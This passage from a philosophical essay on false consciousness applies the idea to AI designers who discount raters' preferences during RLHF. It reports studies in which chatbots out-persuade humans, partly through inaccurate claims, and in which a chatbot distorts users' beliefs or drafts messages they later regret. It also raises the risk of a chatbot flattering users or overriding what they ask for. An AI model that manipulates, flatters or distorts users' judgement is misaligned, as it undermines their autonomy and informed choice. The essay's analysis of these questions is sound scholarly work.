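Roberts traces the problem to the assumption that only ignorance keeps oppressed people from being free. If they are afraid, or cannot rely on one another to act, there is no paradox, because they can trust their wants and lack only the means. He complains that the many critics of the theory of ideology never dealt with the practical problem behind it, so people who cared about self-emancipation had little choice but to reinvent the theory. His diagnosis is convincing for the mill workers who would each lose by striking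 alone, but less helpful for a group that has come to believe it deserves its place.

### Whether anyone can correct the critic

Lukes considers three possible objections to talk of real interests. He agrees with the first two, which are to the Marxist obsession with class and to the dogmatism of "sectarians and party secretaries". The third is that nobody should judge people's beliefs by a standard those people do not share. Lukes replies that one cannot talk about power over beliefs without judging them by such a standard.

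He is right about this, and judging from outside is not sinister. A pharmacist does it when she says a customer has misread a label. This is safe because the customer can use the label to correct her if the pharmacist is the one who misread it.

The Soviet government had no such check when it began forcing peasants into collective farms in late 1929. In theory, its enemies were the *kulaks*, the richer peasants, and poor peasants ought to have welcomed the change. When poor peasants resisted, officials called them *podkulachniki*, or kulak henchmen. Officials could then treat a poor peasant's refusal as a sign of kulak influence rather than as evidence against collective farms.

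The complaint therefore defeats only some false consciousness arguments. It applies to anyone who treats agreement with their own view as the only sign that people have understood their interests, but not to a researcher who says beforehand which findings would make her withdraw the diagnosis.

### Whether the diagnosis insults people

Berlin quotes Kant's remark that nobody may force others to be happy according to his own idea of happiness. He applies the same objection to manipulation, saying that deceiving people for their own benefit treats their ends as less important than one's own. If the party won the village over with faked harvest figures, it would wrong the farmers even without using force.

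Telling people directly that they are mistaken is different from deciding for them. In 1843 Henry Highland Garnet, a Black minister who had escaped from slavery as a child, wrote an address to the slaves of the United States. Roberts quotes its line that it was "sinful in the extreme" for them to submit voluntarily. The diagnosis was harsh, but Garnet was urging the slaves to act and did not offer to decide for them. The South African activist Steve Biko made the same point about his own movement over a century later, when he wrote that Black people did not need a go-between in their struggle.

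The word "voluntary" in Garnet's address is unfair. Most slaves submitted because they knew their owners could whip, sell or kill them. People have good reason to resent a diagnosis that leaves out what they know about their own situation.

Several feminist philosophers have tried to avoid this mistake without giving up on criticism. Lukes quotes Susan Bordo, who denies that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery are "cultural dopes". They know which looks their society rewards, and their income and happiness may depend on having those looks. Bordo still thinks many people are mystified, for instance when they insist that surgery to change a "Jewish" nose is purely a personal preference. A woman could understand what the operation will do for her career but still be deceived about where her dislike of her nose came from.

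Uma Narayan, an Indian philosopher who teaches in the United States, argued in her 2002 essay "Minds of Their Own" that Western writers tend to imagine women in other cultures either as prisoners, who have patriarchal customs forced on them, or as dupes, who embrace the customs completely. Her counterexample was the apparent deference of the Pirzada women of Delhi, whose families look after a Sufi shrine. They live in seclusion and veil themselves when they go out. The sociologist Patricia Jeffery, who studied them in the 1970s, found that they were well aware of the drawbacks. They complained that the veil was hot and awkward, and that seclusion had kept them from getting an education. But they also valued veiling as a mark of propriety, and they depended on the men's income and on their families' good name.

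Narayan describes such women as choosing a bundle of things, some of which they want and some of which they don't, without the power to separate them. They were making a bargain on bad terms, though an observer who saw only the veil might have thought they believed whatever the men had told them. The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti had called such arrangements "patriarchal bargains" in 1988. If the government banned the veil, a Pirzada woman would lose what she gained from the bargain and get nothing in return. Narayan therefore opposes overriding such choices by force but favours giving women more options.

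A woman who strikes a bargain can still have false consciousness. She may bargain shrewdly over the veil and still believe, wrongly, that girls cannot learn mathematics. Describing every act of deference as a bargain would also decide the matter in advance, as Scott did when he assumed prudence in doubtful cases. To find out, researchers have to ask the women, as Jeffery did.

Serene Khader, an American philosopher, keeps more of the diagnosis. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she says that a person's preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would be expected to change in better conditions. But Khader denies that women with such preferences generally lack autonomy. She wants development workers to treat the diagnosis as a suspicion and discuss it with the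 woman before acting on it.

Suppose a village woman turns down a loan for a sewing machine and says that wives should not earn. An aid worker who follows Khader's advice might learn that the woman's husband would stop paying the school fees as soon as she had an income. Her refusal would then be sensible, and the aid worker could look for a way to protect the fees. This is much better than dismissing her as deluded. But the aid worker usually controls the money, so a woman who wants the next loan has a reason to agree that her old opinions were mistaken. Her agreement would be more convincing if the loan did not depend on it.

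Critics can also misread people who hold different values. In *False Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *Beyond Suspicion*, the Israeli sociologist Nissim Mizrachi (2024) treats the charge of false consciousness as part of a wider clash between progressive liberalism and what he calls "rootedness". His main example is the Mizrahim, Israeli Jews whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa. Many of them have less money and status than Jews of European origin, yet they tend to vote for the Right and reject the human-rights politics of liberals who claim to be on their side. Liberals often conclude that Mizrahi voters do not understand their interests. Mizrachi thinks this misreads people who see themselves first as members of a family, a tradition and a people, and who find the liberal picture of the free-standing individual unattractive.

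This is a good objection to anyone who uses "false consciousness" to mean "not liberal". A voter who knows that her party's housing policy will cost her money, but supports it because she cares more about the country's Jewish character, has made no mistake. The objection works less well when the disagreement is about facts. If she thinks the policy will bring money to her town when it will take money away, she is wrong by her own standards, however rooted she is. A rooted outlook can also suit some members of a community better than others, so it matters what the daughters think as well as the fathers.

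The complaint that the argument insults people still partly holds. Critics can largely avoid insulting people by asking for their reasons and taking the answers seriously. But they will sometimes misdiagnose someone, who then has a grievance even if nobody acts on the diagnosis.

### Whether power follows

Lukes writes that recognising a power to mislead people is not "inherently illiberal and paternalist, or a licence for tyranny". His evidence is Mill, who described how men trained women to be willing subjects but did not conclude that anyone should make women's decisions for them. As a Member of Parliament in 1867, Mill moved an amendment to give women the vote on the same terms as men, and lost by 196 votes to 73.

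Mill, for example, made the diagnosis and used it to argue for giving people more say. But he also wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement, and he worked for the East India Company for 35 years. He trusted English women, but not Indians, to judge for themselves. His view of how people's desires form did not settle who should rule them.

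Lukes is right that the notion of false consciousness does not itself license rule by a vanguard, but this is a fairly weak claim. Berlin worried about what people tend to do with the idea, and they may misuse it often even if nothing in it requires them to.

A stronger reply from defenders of the diagnosis is that ignoring distortion also benefits somebody. If a landlord has spent twenty years telling the farmers that they are too stupid to run a larger farm, and the government accepts their vote without question, the landlord has in effect won it. Waiting for people to see through him can also do harm. Lukes mentions the economist Joseph Schumpeter's answer to the saying that you can't fool all the people all the time. Schumpeter thought it was enough to fool them in the short run, because a series of short-run decisions can change history permanently.

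This gives the government a reason to counter the landlord's influence, but it doesn't entitle the government to disregard the vote. It could let the farmers vote in secret, pay for them to visit working collective farms, or lend land to the 30 who want to try one. These measures would make the vote better evidence of what the farmers want, while leaving the decision to them. If they then vote 120 to 80 against, the government has learned something about the landlord's influence, and also that most of the farmers are opposed even after these measures.

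In urgent cases, a government may have to act before it has persuaded anyone, as when it closes a well during a cholera outbreak. Berlin would allow this. The immediate danger justifies closing the well, especially the danger to people who never agreed to run the risk, and that justification lapses when the outbreak ends. It would be the same if the villagers had kept the well open out of ordinary ignorance, so it does not depend on false consciousness.

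The complaint about power is still the hardest to answer, because all these remedies depend on the government's willingness to accept the result. In March 1930, after widespread peasant unrest, Stalin published an article blaming local officials for their excesses, and for a few months peasants could leave the collective farms. The share of households in them fell from more than half to about a quarter by the summer. This was very clear evidence of what the peasants wanted, but they had no way to remove the government or hold it to its concession. The government resumed collectivization, and by the summer of 1931 more than half of the households were in collective farms again. Millions of people died in the famine of the next two years.

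## What follows for AI designers who discount stated preferences

Companies that build AI systems decide whose stated preferences those systems will serve. A *preference filter* is any rule by which the designer of an AI system gives some people's stated preferences less weight, or none. A designer might adopt one because they believe those people have false consciousness, or might apply one for convenience without thinking of it as a judgement about anyone.

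### Where a filter can enter

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A company first trains the model to predict text, then to give replies that people like. The second stage usually involves *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The company uses their choices to build a *reward model*, a program that predicts which replies raters would prefer, and adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

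An AI company has to choose its raters. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that raters have often been crowdworkers, tech workers and university students, who do not represent the world's population. People outside these groups got no weight, though probably nobody had judged their preferences to be distorted. A company can also choose raters on principle. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the people most affected by harmful replies might be the ones to judge them, partly because they tend to know more about the harm.

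The company must then combine the ratings. Pooling them equally amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which a reply earns a point each time a rater ranks it above another. The count reflects the order of each rater's preferences but not their strength. A designer could instead give some raters extra weight or, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention for cases of serious disagreement, go entirely by the person who objects most.

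Designers can also use written principles to filter stated preferences. In Constitutional AI, an AI system judges replies against a short list of principles. A principle such as "encourage financial independence" would override the opinion of every rater who thinks that wives should hand over their wages. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that companies generally write these lists without public participation. They found only one participatory attempt, which included only US citizens.

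Finally, the chatbot can set aside what a user asks for. A woman who wants help transferring her wages to her husband might get advice on opening her own account. (Refusing to help someone hurt a neighbour is different, because the neighbour's safety justifies it and nobody has to diagnose the user.)

### Arguments from adaptive preferences

Three works on *AI alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, argue that designers should not take all preferences at face value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) considers whether AI should serve the preferences people reveal in their behaviour. He objects that people sometimes want things that harm them, or want to control or hurt others. He also cites Sen on how people adapt to deprivation, and warns that a system that served such people's preferences could act on data that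 "reflects entrenched discrimination". He adds that serving the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed would require "a corrective lens or filter".

Gabriel sees that this filter would not remove every harmful preference, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody. He also asks who has the right to choose an AI system's principles, and looks for a fair procedure that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. He accepts the diagnosis but does not conclude that designers may act on it as they see fit.

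Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Lukács and the French Marxist Louis Althusser when they say that oppressive norms shape preferences in ways "we intuitively regard as contrary to an individual's best interests". Intuition is a weak basis for deciding which preferences to discount, because designers from different backgrounds will have different intuitions about, say, a wife without savings. The paper's more cautious proposal is that a chatbot should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people concerned would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant helps people make informed choices and stays neutral about which option is best when the choice is hard. The paper also warns that a single AI system built to satisfy humanity's combined preferences would probably lead to "a tyranny of creator values".

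Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on feminist and critical race scholarship to argue that inequality systematically shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and obedience. They note that public health campaigns deliberately try to change preferences about smoking, and describe such efforts as a necessary response to distorted preferences. But many smokers say they want to stop, which makes smoking an easier case than that of a wife who prefers to let her husband manage the money and has expressed no wish to change.

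None of these works gives designers a rule for deciding whose preferences to discount. A designer who wanted a rule would be tempted to use group membership, which is often the only relevant thing a company knows about its raters.

### A vote of sixty to forty

Suppose 100 women compare two replies to a user who asks how to pay her wages into her husband's account. Reply A explains how. Reply B urges her to open her own account. Sixty raters prefer A and 40 prefer B. Forty of the women who prefer A belong to a community whose women the designer judges to be dominated.

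If the designer gives each of those 40 women a weight of *w*, A's total is 20 + 40*w* and B's is 40, so B wins when *w* is below 0.5. Now suppose that domination has in fact distorted the preferences of only 15 of the 40.

| What the designer does | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts everyone equally | 60 | 40 |
| Gives all 40 women half weight | 40 | 40 |
| Removes the 15 distorted preferences | 45 | 40 |
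| Removes all 40 women | 20 | 40 |
| Gives all 40 women double weight | 100 | 40 |

A stays ahead if the designer removes only the 15 distorted preferences, but removing all 40 women's preferences wrongly reverses the result because it also discards 25 sound ones. If she knows that 15 are distorted but not which ones, she could give each of the 40 women a weight of 25/40, or 0.625. The totals would again be 45 and 40, but each of the 25 women with sound preferences would lose three-eighths of a vote.

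Even removing exactly the right 15 may give the wrong answer, since a woman with a distorted preference for A would not necessarily have chosen B without the domination. B should win if more than ten of the 15 would have chosen it, but A should win by 53 to 47 if only seven would have. The designer has to learn what these women would have wanted, which she can't do by removing their votes.

She has also examined only the people who prefer A. Some of the 40 who prefer B may have learned from bank advertisements that every modern woman needs an account. If 15 of them did, and the designer removes 15 from each side, A leads by 45 to 25.

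The last row of the table shows another difficulty, which is that two relevant considerations can conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a reason to listen most to the people a harm affects, which favours giving the 40 women more weight. But they also say that oppressive norms can distort preferences, which favours giving the women less. If a designer may choose between these considerations after seeing the ratings, she can pick the one that leads to the reply she prefers.

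### What the designer would have to show

Lukes requires both a counterfactual and a mechanism, and a filter that discounts stated preferences should meet the same requirement. Knowing that a woman belongs to a dominated community provides neither. As a counterfactual, the designer might find that women from the same community who have managed their own money prefer B. As a mechanism, she might find that local preachers or husbands taught the others that wives should have no money of their own. She would also have to say which standard of real interests she is using, since the conclusion about the same wife can depend on the standard.

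Ordinary ratings are poor evidence of whether domination has shaped what a rater wants. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, a comparison of two replies doesn't record why the rater chose one, or how much she cared. She may have picked A because she thinks wives should have no money, or because it answers the question and B doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that companies usually ask raters whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it for themselves. A rater who has her own money could reasonably call A more helpful. Discounting her rating as a product of domination would discard a competent judgement of helpfulness.

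Asking raters for their reasons would help, but the reasons are also hard to interpret. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries who described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. When two people independently coded a tenth of the answers for the values they mentioned, their agreement was only moderate (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If careful readers often disagree about which values a person has mentioned, a designer can hardly tell from a click whether domination produced the rater's preference.

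### Designers and vanguards

A designer who discounts the 40 women's stated preferences is like a revolutionary party that discounts farmers' votes, since both claim to know what people would want if they were free of someone else's influence.

The designer can check her beliefs more easily than a party can. She can show different replies to randomly chosen users and ask them months later what they think, whereas a party that has merged a village's plots cannot easily tell what would have happened otherwise. But she usually knows much less about the people. A party organiser who has lived in the village knows who owes money to whom, while the designer may know only a rater's age, country and a few hundred clicks.

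It is harder to say whether the company or the party is more accountable. Users can switch to another chatbot, and a government can regulate the company, while the farmers can't remove the party. But the farmers know when they have lost their land, whereas raters and users may never find out that the company has discounted the raters' answers, even though this changes the replies users get. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that companies reveal little about how they do this stage of training.

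The party and the AI company also have different things at stake. The party wants the farmers' land, while the company earns money from satisfied users, so it has a motive to accept their preferences, including distorted ones. It may therefore be more likely to flatter people than to overrule them. The designer also suffers none of the harm if a husband turns violent because his wife followed the chatbot's advice.

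A party governs one country, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users in many countries, and a mistake in its reward model can affect all of them at once. Even without a filter, if raters prefer reply A to reply B by 60 to 40, the chatbot can end up giving reply A nearly every time, because the company trains it to produce whichever reply scores higher.

The comparison fails most clearly on force, because a woman who gets reply B can ignore it and transfer her wages anyway. The company has discounted what some people want without overruling anyone. This would change if, for example, a government used the system to decide who receives a benefit and people had no other way to apply.

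The comparison also fails because the party could have left the farmers alone, whereas a designer has to choose some raters and combine their answers somehow. So a critic who objects that she has given some people less weight also has to show that her reason for doing so is bad, or that the people affected have no way to challenge it.

### When the system shapes the wants

So far, the suspects in shaping what people want have been husbands, preachers and banks. A chatbot can also change what people want, and when it does, its maker may be exercising Lukes's third dimension of power.

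The best evidence that chatbots can change opinions comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, reported by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

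The AI systems won mainly by saying more. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

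In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control conversation, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the opinion studies, typically ten months later, the AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. But most chatbot users have more than one conversation, and the experiments do not show what a year of conversations would do.

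This is better evidence of a relevant counterfactual than Crenson had for Gary, because participants were randomly assigned to talk to a persuader or not. The study also identifies a probable mechanism, the number of claims. It doesn't show domination, since nothing suggests that the participants' new opinions were against their interests, and it doesn't show that anyone lost a grievance. A housing company could test for lost grievances by giving 1,000 randomly chosen tenants a chatbot that explains why rents have to rise, and another 1,000 a chatbot that only books repairs. If a year later 30% of the first group and 45% of the second think their rent is unfair, the company has changed what its tenants complain about. Whether it has misled them depends on whether the explanations were true.

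Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that equal access to persuasive AI would not remove the problem. Even if every political party can use the same system, its supplier still decides which positions it will argue for.

### "Inauthentic" value judgements

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a related problem in ordinary AI use. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers define people as disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are "inauthentic to their values", or act against those values. By values, they mean deeper guiding principles rather than passing preferences. Living by such values is close to what Enoch calls nonalienation. Disempowerment differs from false consciousness because nobody has to gain from the distortion.

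They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated three risks in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe: that Claude would distort a user's beliefs, that the user was handing over moral judgements to it, and that the user was handing over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the rates for the other two were between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% comes to about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risk of some kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

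The ratings are approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of the AI model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it on all but the severe ones.

The study measures how far users delegate their judgement. It also can't establish whether a value judgement is inauthentic, because a transcript seldom reveals a person's deeper values. Someone who repeatedly asks Claude "am I wrong?" may be giving up her own judgement, or she may be collecting opinions and also asking her sister. The researchers acknowledge this and looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as regret. They found that Claude had distorted users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and their actions in 0.018%, for instance when someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".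 They detected no distorted value judgements in that week's sample, though they may have missed some because people rarely return to the same conversation to report a regret.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had been distorted, probably because many of these users had expressed regret.

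Users who gave a thumbs-up in risky conversations may simply have received good advice, and the sample includes only people who chose to leave a rating, so it is uncertain whether designers should give those ratings less weight. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 invented conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies. Choosing the replies the model scored highest barely changed how common disempowering replies were. Training on user approval could plausibly be dangerous, but this test doesn't show that Anthropic's training makes the problem worse.

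Even so, this kind of filter is easier to justify than one aimed at the 40 women. The suspected influence is the company's own, so the company can reduce it and see what happens. It could randomly give some users a version of Claude that asks what they think before offering a verdict, then ask both groups a month later whether they stand by what they did. If users of the ordinary version approve at the time but later regret what they did much more often than the other group, the company has a good reason to discount their first rating. A company that can measure its effects on users also can't claim that it had no way of knowing about them, which matters in Lukes's account of who exercises power.

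Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how much an AI system may influence people's preferences. They would compare how those preferences develop with the system to how they would develop under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and cap both the total difference and how much the system can add to it at any one step. They would also require that the system not increase users' factual errors or set their short-term wants against their deeper values. Users would have to endorse the result on reflection, and the system would have to keep their options open when its estimate of what they want is uncertain.

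They admit that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where people's preferences already reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction, and say that intervention may then be needed to preserve people's agency. This exception could undo the limit. A company that may push harder whenever it judges people's preferences to be harmful has a strong reason to make that judgement, and its system can then help persuade people to agree. If the chatbot gives reply B to a million wives and most of them later say that every woman needs her own account, the designer will be tempted to count this as proof that their earlier preference was distorted. Given the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, the designer would first have to rule out that the chatbot had talked them into it.

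### The case for no filter

A designer could refuse to judge anyone's preferences, count all raters equally and let the chatbot do what each user asks. Outsiders could check whether a company followed this rule much more easily than they could check a filter based on the company's opinion of people's upbringing. The rule would also respect users' right to run their own lives, and it would avoid the mistake of discounting what 25 women say because of what happened to 15 others.

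Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people want guardrails on what AI systems will say, while others reject them and may call them censorship. A designer who sides with one group because the other seems misguided needs a better reason than her own preference.

Counting raters equally has problems too. If the company recruits 90 of its 100 raters from one country, counting them equally hardly helps people elsewhere. Most raters may also overlook an insult aimed at a minority, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, and the chatbot will then repeat it. But the company can deal with both problems without judging anyone's preferences to be distorted, by recruiting raters from the places where people use the chatbot and letting members of the minority say what insults them.

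A chatbot can also give different users different replies, so it doesn't have to settle every disagreement by a vote. The farmers' plots, by contrast, either merge or stay separate. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what AI should do by default and what it should do if someone asks. The company still has to choose a default, but a mistaken one is much less serious because users who dislike it can change it.

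The hardest case for a rule against filtering stated preferences is a wife who asks a chatbot how to transfer her wages and has never heard that the law lets her keep them. If the chatbot only explains the transfer, she remains uninformed. It could mention the law in one sentence and then explain the transfer. She would learn a fact that someone may have kept from her, and the chatbot would not have discounted what she said she wanted.
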